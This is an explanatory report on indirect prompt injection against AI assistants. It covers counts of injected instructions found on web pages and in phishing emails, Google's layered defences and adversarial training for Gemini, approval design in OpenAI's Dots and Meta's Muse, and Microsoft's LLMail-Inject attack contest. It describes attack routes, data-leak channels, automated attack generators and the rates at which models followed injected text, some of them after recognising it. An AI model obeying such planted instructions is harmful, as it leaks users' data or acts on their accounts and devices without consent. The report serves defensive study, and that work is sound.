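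Both arguments lead to conclusions that are too broad when applied to every product. A better test, as with Google's unlocked door, is whether the maker could have blocked the harmful outcome while keeping the feature. By that test, Russell's system prompt reports are weak because he showed no harmful outcome to block. FireTail's report is stronger because three competing assistants resisted the attack and could still summarise email. LayerX's is stronger still because Claude could read a calendar and run commands while still asking the user before running a command in response to calendar content. Anthropic objects that the user had turned off these permission requests, so its case depends on how clearly the product explained what that choice allowed.

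David C's history of SQL injection suggests that leaving such choices to customers leads to breaches. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the attacks are now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave as firms add language models to most applications. Safer defaults would not end prompt injection attacks, and David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" them.

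### What a patch and a CVE cover

A patch for one of these attacks usually closes only one route. After Microsoft fixed the leak Rehberger had reported in 2024, he wrote that prompt injection was "of course" still possible. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot has two parts of the lethal trifecta by default. The third part, a channel for sending data out, is the obvious place for a repair, but researchers keep finding new channels.

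The latest examples are three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs named ReLeak. As in EchoLeak, the email did nothing until the user asked Copilot a question. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and Cato knew of no real attacks. In one case, a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. The fix for EchoLeak had not protected customers from the new attacks, but this doesn't show that it failed to stop EchoLeak itself.

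Repairs can also take longer than researchers expect. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) explains that Håkon Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days to deal with a flaw involving Word and Copilot, then extended the period twice, to 144 days. David C advises keeping detailed logs both before and after a fix. Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early. Radware's researchers did need several versions to get past OpenAI's safeguards, but they were attacking their own account. A criminal could do the same, leaving no failed attempts in the victim's logs.

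EchoLeak's entry showed that the CVE catalogue suits hosted assistants poorly. More broadly, AI flaws are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. A CVE can identify one attack route through one product. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak data, and patched it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. As with EchoLeak, customers had no update to install.

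In LayerX's case, by contrast, the extensions were on users' own computers, where people could have removed them or changed their permissions, so a public warning would have been more useful. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* described the flaw as apparently unresolved and gave its score, but no CVE. Firms may also keep accepted flaws private. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid for reports of injection flaws in AI agents without publicising them. The lack of a CVE for an assistant therefore doesn't mean that researchers have found nothing wrong with it.

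### When users install the connection themselves

Responsibility is easiest to assign when an extension contains an ordinary programming error, because whoever wrote the faulty code can correct it and the user only has to install the new version. Koi Security found such errors in three official Claude extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and BeyondMachines reports a severity score of 8.9 for them. The Next Web reports three CVEs in a connector that Anthropic had published for the programming tool Git.

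In LayerX's attack, both extensions could work exactly as their developers intended. One read calendar events and the other ran commands. The danger came from combining them, which neither developer controlled, because Claude passed text from the first to the second. This weakens Anthropic's comparison with third-party software. Installing a calendar program requires trusting the company that made it, but installing these two extensions also requires trusting everyone who can send the user an invitation.

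Anthropic is still right that users made a choice, and it cannot inspect every combination on every computer. But it distributes the extensions through its own marketplace with one-click installation, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that they run without the isolation Chrome gives its browser extensions. Roy Paz of LayerX called for a "shared responsibility" model that sets out who secures each layer. The obvious division would make developers responsible for errors in their extensions, Anthropic for the default permissions and the warnings about dangerous combinations, and users for overriding a warning they could reasonably understand.

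CSO Online describes a debate over how to divide this work between AI vendors and their customers' security chiefs. A large company can forbid its staff to connect a calendar to anything that runs commands. Someone using Claude at home has no security department to set such rules and depends much more on the product's default settings.

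## Injected instructions found in real emails and web pages

Researchers staged the attacks on Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT with accounts they controlled. By 2026, other people were putting instructions for AI systems into web pages and emails, and security firms had begun publishing their findings. A report of prompt injection "in the wild" can mean that the text exists, that an assistant read it, that the assistant obeyed it, or that someone was harmed, but almost all of the public evidence shows only that the text exists.

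### How much of it is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They used software to search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, some of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The rest were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

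Injected instructions can be hard to separate from other instructions to AI agents on web pages. For example, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report on real injections, opens with a request that AI agents not follow its examples.

The confirmed pages make up about eight per million. An assistant that opened 20 random pages a day would open one roughly every 17 years, so Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* exaggerates in describing the open web as slowly filling with traps. But assistants don't open pages at random. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler, in which attackers first pushed their sites up the search results. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

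Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. These additions are weak evidence of how common injections are, because the researchers found them by searching for known phrases. One template, with small variations, accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Fewer than 2% were in comments or other posts by visitors. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

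In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, which covered several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. Software looked for known injection phrases, Gemini judged what the suspicious text was for, and people checked the results. Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts, so the totals could be in the tens or the thousands.

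### What the writers wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
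| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this text comes from website owners who want to stop companies' software from copying their pages, or at least to spoil what it collects. An ordinary user whose assistant reads such a page might get a useless summary, but the owner probably wasn't thinking of that user.

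Google similarly found mostly pranks, attempts to rise in AI search results or deter AI agents, and guidance that site owners wanted included in summaries. It found a small number of attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports more worrying results. In its data, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content checks. Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages cover. Its sample must also differ greatly from the one Khodayari and colleagues used, because visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while they found only 236 visible injections in 15,387.

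Unit 42 rates the severity of an injected instruction by what its writer intended, partly because it has little information about which attacks succeed. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no AI system would obey it. Google found similar instructions to delete a user's files and thought they were unlikely to work.

### How many sought an action through a tool

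Few of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found clearly tried to make an AI system do more than produce text. They classed 157, about 1%, as attempts to run a command, though some of those only asked for the command to appear in the answer. Another 598 were traps for AI visitors, some of which tried to make the visitor contact an outside address. Even if both groups are counted in full, the total is 755, or about 5%.

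The share is much higher in the cases that security firms chose to describe. Unit 42 lists twelve besides its main example, and six of them sought an action. Four of those involved payments or purchases, and two tried to delete data or crash a machine. A seventh case sought a company's contact details. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 report for the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live pages. Five sought an action: a payment, a donation, a deletion, a visit to an administrator's page and the sending of a secret key. One payment case appears in both lists, so 10 of the 21 different cases sought an action, or 11 if the request for contact details counts. Both firms presumably picked cases that would interest their readers, so the true proportion is probably closer to the 1% to 5% from the larger study.

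It is also hard to tell real attacks from pranks. In the case that appears in both lists, the instruction is meant to make an agent send $5,000 to a named payment account. Sewani takes the exact amount and the detailed steps as signs of a real attack rather than a test. But Unit 42's list of addresses shows that the account has the same name as one of the websites carrying the instruction. This makes its owner unusually easy to trace, which fits a prank at least as well. The page that was meant to obtain a secret key may be part of a game, since Sewani also lists a "secret flag" among the data involved, and contestants in hacking competitions look for flags.

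### Phishing emails with two readers

The emails are better evidence of criminal intent than most of the web pages, because the injected text accompanies an obvious fraud. On 7 October 2026 the email security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. The human reader received a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden text was meant to make any assistant that summarised the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent.

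The attack works even if the assistant can only read email. The user asks for a summary, and the assistant recommends a message the user had ignored. This is the social engineering that Google cited when it rejected FireTail's report, and here the assistant persuades the user. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) quotes a developer, Apollo Raines, who thinks people have learned to distrust emails but not their assistants.

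Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text meant to add a false task to the assistant's summary, so that an employee would change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, but the approver would need to check with the supplier, because the false task would look like the assistant's own advice.

Sublime Security, which also sells email protection, observed a second campaign the same month, on 22 October, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, typically went to financial controllers, and posed as messages from the target company's own founders or chief executive. They also contained an invisible instruction for agents that summarise or act on email.

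Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Most attacks that researchers have demonstrated on assistants enter through email, but the detailed counts of real injected instructions all come from web pages.

### Whether an assistant would obey

Underhill points out in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that an agent may ignore malicious text it encounters. Malicious text in an email may not even reach the model. Arntz notes that this depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the message.

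Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these injections. They picked 100 different injections at random from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model saw every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Small open models did so in 50 of 1,200 runs and closed-source models in 5 of 800.

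The success rate was 3.9% when the model received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% when it received the page's HTML code. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the code, absent from plain text, that a passage was hidden from human readers. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when the model received the full response from the web server, but that figure makes the models look more resistant than they were, because in 25.8% of those runs the input was too long for them to produce a usable answer.

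This result doesn't count against Barracuda's advice to strip out hidden material before a model reads an email, because that advice includes removing the hidden words. The plain-text versions in the test kept those words and lost the clues.

Closed-source models pointed out an injection in about a quarter of runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model recognised the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

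The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to the danger for an assistant with tools. The models could only write summaries, so the test didn't show whether they would have made a payment or deleted a file. Most of the injections were also crude, and an attacker focused on one target could keep revising the text, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak. But real assistants may have defences that the test left out.

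The firms give no examples of an assistant obeying injected instructions outside the test. Unit 42's main case is a scam advertisement, found in December 2025, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in its heading, but writes below that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. Sewani writes that all ten cases end with a real-world action, but documents only the pages.

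### Criminals selling injection tools

According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, criminals on closed forums are discussing indirect injection and advertising tools for it. The tools produce emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

An advertised product may not work or find buyers. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process one of the sample documents as its maker intended. It calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. Still, the sellers have gone from discussing the methods to offering products, and the attack that made Gemini operate home devices began with calendar invitations.

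All of Proofpoint's examples are attempts to steal data, such as passwords or financial files, and none involves a home device. This makes commercial sense, because a thief can sell stolen data from anywhere but has to be nearby to make use of an open window.

Proofpoint speculates that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Google's related explanation is that these attacks used to be difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when an attack got through. Both explanations suggest that the small number of recorded incidents is at least partly due to a lack of interested attackers. OWASP's compilers credited security teams instead. If Proofpoint and Google are right, the number could rise even if defences don't get worse. Both companies expect more attacks.

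### No confirmed victims in these reports

Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42, Sewani and Proofpoint do not confirm any case in which a real attacker used injected text to operate someone's home device or leak someone's inbox. Mascellino and Arntz do not confirm one either in their accounts of Barracuda's findings.

The studies of web pages could hardly have found a case of an assistant obeying an injection, because they searched for text, and a page looks the same whether or not an assistant has obeyed it. They also covered only part of the web. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI visitors alone. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, unfamiliar wording and instructions inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

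Researchers cannot access most private inboxes. Email security firms can see the messages that pass through their filters, but may not see what an assistant then does with them.

A company could also record a successful attack as ordinary phishing or invoice fraud. If an assistant's summary persuaded an employee to open Barracuda's attachment or pay a false invoice, the company would find malware or a missing payment. Nobody would know that the assistant had played a part unless an investigator asked how the employee had come across the email and could still find the summary.

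Most of the firms looking for these attacks sell protection against them. Unit 42 names four Palo Alto Networks products in its opening summary, and Sewani ends by telling Forcepoint's customers that they are protected. This affects which cases the firms publish and how alarming they make them sound. It doesn't make the findings false, and both reports list the web addresses so that others can check them. Khodayari, an independent researcher working with academics, had no security product to promote and found mostly nonsense and notices to keep out.

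The companies that run assistants could provide much better evidence. They could check which users' assistants had read a known malicious email and which tools those assistants called next. Barracuda can count the emails it intercepts, but it would need those companies' records to count the ones it missed that an assistant obeyed.

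## Google's layered defence of Gemini

Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* on 13 June 2025, thirteen days before it sent Nassi and colleagues its response to their calendar attack. The document describes five layers of protection around Gemini, in addition to training that makes the model itself more resistant to these attacks.

Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise the day's messages, and one of them is a stranger's email containing a hidden instruction. The instruction is meant to make Gemini delete the user's appointments for Saturday and put a link to a fake sign-in page in its answer.

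### One email, five layers

The email first has to get past Gmail's ordinary filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure covers conventional threats, and an email can contain an injected instruction without looking like any of them.

The next layer is a set of content classifiers, models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Google was still rolling them out that June. If they flag the stranger's email, both of the attacker's aims fail, because Gemini leaves the email out and summarises the rest. If everything Gemini has fetched looks malicious, the user gets no summary at all.

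Classifiers also make mistakes. Google gives no error rate, but if its classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails, someone who receives 100 emails a day would find about one missing from their summary each day. A more lenient classifier would flag fewer harmless emails but let more attacks through. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder filter that looks for improbable strings of words. They set it to reject 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

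If the classifiers miss the email, Gemini reads it along with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement". The reminders add little text for the model to process, but they could make it too cautious when the user does want it to do what a message asks. They may also fail, because they are text just like the attacker's instructions, and the model may follow those instead.

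Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried four defences that change the text Gemini reads. Three helped only slightly, but a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the fetched content, helped more. A description of injection attacks placed before the content did much less, so the position of a reminder seems to matter. The warning would not have applied to deleting Saturday's appointments, because that reveals no private information.

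If Gemini follows the email's instructions and writes the fake link into its summary, the third layer can still remove the link before the user sees it. This layer checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a note. It also blocks images from outside addresses, so Google considers Gemini immune to EchoLeak's method of leaking data. The user loses some harmless images and perhaps an occasional genuine link. A link to a fake page that Safe Browsing hasn't yet identified could still get through, as could a false claim with no link.

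OpenAI uses a different test for links that its agents open automatically. It checks whether a separate index of public web pages already contains the exact address. If not, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning before the link opens. This should catch many leaks, because an address containing someone's private details is unlikely to be in the index. It would also interrupt a user whose colleague has sent a private link to a document.

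Removing a link does not protect the calendar, but the fourth layer, confirmation, can stop the deletion by making Gemini ask the user before it acts. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini displays the three it has found and waits for approval. This adds a step for users who do want the events deleted. The victim of the stranger's email asked only for a summary, so a request to delete appointments should look odd to them, but the attack still succeeds if they approve it without thinking.

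In the last layer, Gemini notifies the user when another layer has caught an attack, and links to an explanation. The notice is useful because the email is still in the inbox, where the user might open it and click its malicious link. People may learn to ignore the notices if there are many false alarms, and an attack that gets past every other layer produces no notice.

### Training Gemini on attacks

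Google also uses adversarial training, in which engineers collect attacks that fool a model and train it to respond safely to them. Google DeepMind (2025) said that finding these attacks by hand is slow, especially when models change quickly, so it built software to find them.

Shi and colleagues used three programs that each wrote an injected instruction, tried it on Gemini and revised it based on the result. Two, TAP and Actor-Critic, wrote in ordinary language, while the third, Beam Search, also added random fragments of text. In every setting, at least one of the programs produced an instruction that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

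The researchers then built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations in which a user asks Gemini to use a tool, with invented private details for an attacker to steal.
2. They inserted attacks from the three programs, and used a fourth program to turn these into thousands of successful variations.
3. For each successful attack, they ran the model again with the warning about private information, which usually produced a safe answer. A classifier then helped them keep only the answers that did the user's task and ignored the attacker's.

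Google trained Gemini 2.5 on the resulting pairs of attacks and safe answers, which in effect taught the model to behave as if the warning were always there. Google also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the example answers from the third step.

To measure the gain, Shi and colleagues reran the three attack programs against Gemini 2.5. The attacker tried to make Gemini pass on a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool.

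| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of test conversations in which the program's single best instruction worked. The training cut the average from 89% to 42%, a little more than halving it. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but they mean percentage points.

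Training almost eliminated successful attacks that used random text, but attacks in ordinary language still often worked. The worst result was TAP's 94.6% success rate in the calendar test. The lack of calendar examples in training can't fully explain it, because the other two attack programs' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably offset some of the training's effect. They found that models better at following instructions can also be easier to attack.

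In an earlier test, Google gave Gemini 2.5 a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the programs had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model but only 18% of the time on the new one. The success rates rose again once the programs could adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5, as a determined attacker would. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

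Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it seems to account for most of the protection. But Shi and colleagues point out that the warning would be hard to use in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust.

These tests were harsher than ordinary use because Gemini always fetched the malicious item and the tests left out the protections that Google puts around the model. Even so, a 6.2% success rate is about one conversation in 16, which would be far too high when an attacker can email thousands of people.

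### Google's defences in 2026

According to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google had organised its defences as a continuous cycle by April 2026. Google learns of new attacks through its own testers and attack software, its reward program and public reports. Staff reproduce each one and add it to a catalogue, and a system called Simula generates variations. Engineers use these to retrain the classifiers, rewrite the reminders and train Gemini itself.

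A central policy engine now controls the fixed rules, including confirmations and the removal of links. It also limits which tools Gemini can use in sequence, a measure similar to one Nassi and colleagues had proposed. Such a rule could stop Gemini from deleting appointments right after reading the stranger's email. It could also block a user's own request to update the calendar from an email, unless the rule allows changes that the user has confirmed.

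Engineers can change these rules much faster than they can retrain a model. For an urgent threat, they can block any text that matches a particular pattern. This can stop a known attack while they work on a better defence, but an attacker may be able to get past the block just by changing the wording.

Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no rate. The only figure in the update is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures Google's effort rather than how well users are protected. The simulated attacks come from the same expanded catalogue, so good results could be misleading, as the 18% was, unless Google also adapts the attacks to each new defence.

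Google doesn't expect to finish this work. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and that an attack may succeed even without direct input from the user. In that case, there may be nobody looking at the screen when Gemini asks for confirmation.

### Which actions should need approval

Díaz and colleagues recommend explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments or changing security settings. Google's calendar example goes further, since deleting even one event may trigger a confirmation request. Google also uses confirmations for device control.

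Whether Gemini should ask for confirmation depends on what led to the action as well as the type of action. Gemini doesn't need to check before switching on a lamp for someone who has just asked for more light, but a question is reasonable if it tries to do so after reading a stranger's email and the user has never mentioned the lamp. A developer could require approval when an action is hard to reverse, or when it follows outside content and the user didn't ask for it. Ordinary software can easily record whether Gemini has read an outside email. Deciding whether the user asked for the action is harder and may need a model that an attacker could also fool.

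Confirmation protects users only from actions for which the developer thought to require it. In ShadowLeak, for example, the agent leaked data by opening a web page. A research agent opens pages constantly, so asking permission each time would make it impractical.

Frequent requests also make approval a habit. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and that Anthropic calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". Most of the requests were presumably reasonable, and a careful person would have approved them too, so the 93% doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test would mix in harmful requests and count how many people refused them.

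Asking users for approval less often probably makes each request safer, provided that the developer keeps the requests for risky actions. If an assistant asked 20 times a day and its user were attacked once a year, the malicious request would arrive among about 7,300 harmless ones. If it asked once a week, there would be only about 52 harmless ones.

The wording of a confirmation request can also influence the user, as it did the simulated users in Wang and colleagues' tests. If a model has obeyed a malicious email and also writes the explanation next to the "approve" button, the attacker may have influenced that explanation. It would be safer for ordinary software to write the request from the details of the action, such as the recipient's full address, the amount of money or the names of the events.

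### Why a spoken yes is weaker

When Gemini displays the events it is about to delete, the user can check the list and notice one that shouldn't be there. A voice assistant has to either read the whole list aloud, in which case users may stop listening, or shorten it, which could leave out an important detail. For example, a user who agrees to delete "Saturday's events" may not know that one of them is a hospital appointment.

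A spoken answer is also less certain than a tap on a button. A tap can go directly to the software that carries out the action, which can link it to one specific request. Speech has to pass through speech recognition, and a model may then have to decide what the speaker meant. This is a particular problem with injected instructions, because in the attack on home devices Gemini acted after the user simply said "thank you".

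A microphone may also pick up a "yes" from a child, a guest or the television, or one the user meant for somebody else. A tap on an unlocked phone is better evidence that the account's owner agreed, though people can tap without reading and lend their phones to others.

Some users need to use their voice because they are driving, have their hands full or can't see a screen. Fixed software could read the exact action to them and ask them to repeat a detail, such as which door to unlock. This is slower than saying yes, so it makes sense only for actions that could do real harm. If the user can safely wait, the assistant could send the request to their phone instead.

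### Google's principles and its case for two kinds of control

Díaz and colleagues base their approach on three principles. The first is that every agent should have known human controllers, and the system must reliably distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads. A shared agent must also identify who is giving each instruction, so that one person's request doesn't accidentally trigger an action that affects someone else.

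They also want an agent's powers to be limited and to change with the task. For example, an agent should not be able to delete files while it is helping with creative writing. By the same reasoning, a request to summarise email should not give Gemini the power to delete appointments. Users should also be able to inspect and withdraw permissions. Gemini's automatic access to newly added home devices fits this principle poorly.

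Finally, an agent's actions should be observable through logs that record what it read, which tools it used, what details it gave them, what it produced and, ideally, its reasoning. These logs would contain much private information, so Díaz and colleagues say developers must store them securely.

These principles are goals and don't necessarily describe what Gemini does today. Willison (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* that Google calls the framework "aspirational".

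Díaz and colleagues put the principles into practice by combining deterministic controls, which are fixed rules in ordinary software, with the judgement of models. The policy engine applies the fixed rules to each action the agent requests, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks about purchases between $100 and $500. A model manipulated by an injection can't override the limit, and engineers can test the rule in advance.

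Fixed rules don't account for context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be doing what its user asked, or it may be stealing data. Díaz and colleagues suggest blocking emails to outside recipients after the agent has read something from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. This rule wouldn't cover a stranger's first email, because the sender isn't yet known to be suspicious. Treating every stranger as suspicious would interrupt many people who only wanted to forward a message.

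Models judge context better than written rules do, and they can recognise attacks that no rule covers. Díaz and colleagues suggest having a model examine the agent's plan and predict whether it will end badly. Such a prediction could trigger stricter rules. But the researchers consider models inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions, because new attacks can fool models in unpredictable ways.

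Combining model-based defences with fixed rules makes sense mainly because they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But classifiers, reminders and adversarial training all rely on models that read the attacker's text, so wording that gets past one may well get past the others, and an attacker can keep revising it. A fixed rule, such as a spending limit, doesn't depend on the text. The combination is safest if a model's judgement can make the fixed rules stricter but never looser, because an attacker who manipulates the model still faces the original limit.

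### Approvals in Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse also combine user permissions with a separate check on what the agent does. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give a dot goals, define what it can do on its own, and can set Custom Rules. A separate check runs before a dot acts. Users can also review a dot's work and pause it at any time, according to *Getting started with your dot*.

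A dot can continue working between conversations, so the user's choices about what it may do on its own matter more. An approval request may arrive hours after the user set the goal, when they no longer remember exactly what they asked for. Reviewing the work afterwards helps with a bad draft, but not with an email already sent to a stranger.

Purchases through Wallet, OpenAI's feature for buying things within ChatGPT, require the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US on 2 December 2026. Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. For its workspace agents, a separate product for organisations, OpenAI requires human approval by default for actions that can change data. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* adds that an agent's author can change that setting, so an employee can't assume that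 every agent at work will ask first.

Meta's separate check, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services, and either allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Google's policy engine has the same three outcomes. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is "kept apart from Muse at the system level". It also describes Sentinel as a second agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions. If so, prompt injection could work on Sentinel too, especially if it reads the same untrusted text as Muse.

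Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. Permissions that expire are a good defence against forgotten connections, such as a work inbox linked for a single trip. Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something, and keeps a record of what it has done. Meta executives told Axios that they were wary of asking too often, because people may start to approve requests by reflex.

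Muse can't see the user's passwords or payment details. When it pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, the shop receives a card number that works only once, according to PPC Land. This prevents a dishonest shop from charging the card again later, but approval still has to prevent a first purchase that the user never wanted.

ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reports that users can connect Muse to smart-home functions as well as email. Someone who connects both should find out whether Muse asks before operating a lock or a heater, since a rule for emails and purchases wouldn't cover those devices. They should do this even with the separate check, because Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before its launch.

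## Controlled tests of email and home assistants

Between December 2024 and April 2025, a team led mainly by Microsoft researchers let the public attack a simulated email assistant, with cash prizes for the best results. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people submitted 461,640 emails. People wrote these attacks knowing which defences they faced, whereas Google had used software to write the attacks in its tests of Gemini.

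### Microsoft's email contest

Each participant played a stranger who could send the user one email. A simulated user then asked the assistant a routine question, and the assistant searched the inbox and read several messages. The attack succeeded if the assistant read the stranger's email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they learned which of these steps had worked and were not penalised for failed attempts.

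The organisers used four set-ups:

- The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, and the attacker's comes second.
- The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, and the attacker's is in the middle.
- The user asks about a project. The model sees the attacker's email only if the search ranks it among the ten most relevant.
- The user asks about a budget, with the same kind of search, and the message sent to the attacker must contain a profit forecast from another email.

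The last set-up is a data theft much like EchoLeak, which the researchers mention as a reason for choosing email.

Participants faced one of four defences, or all of them together. Spotlighting marks the outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that checks the text for signs of an injection. The "LLM judge" is a language model that the organisers prompted to do the same. TaskTracker compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to detect drift from the user's task. The organisers ran every combination on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 40 challenges.

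### Success by defence

About 3,000 of the 370,724 emails in the first phase, less than 1%, completed the attack. The detectors stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked. Emails that were better at manipulating the model also tended to be easier to detect. About 19% of the emails that a detector flagged had made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of those that no detector flagged.

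The 1% figure depends partly on how long people kept trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to measure the share of teams that eventually solved a challenge they had attempted. The first results column below gives that share for the profit forecast set-up with GPT-4o-mini. The second covers the whole first phase and counts only teams that succeeded. The third comes from a later rerun of the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant use its email tool.

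| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | Attacks detected in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The judge detected 99.4% of the 25,323 attack emails, yet almost a third of teams beat it. This is possible because participants had written many of the emails to get past other defences. The judge also missed about 150 emails, and a team needed only one successful email to beat it.

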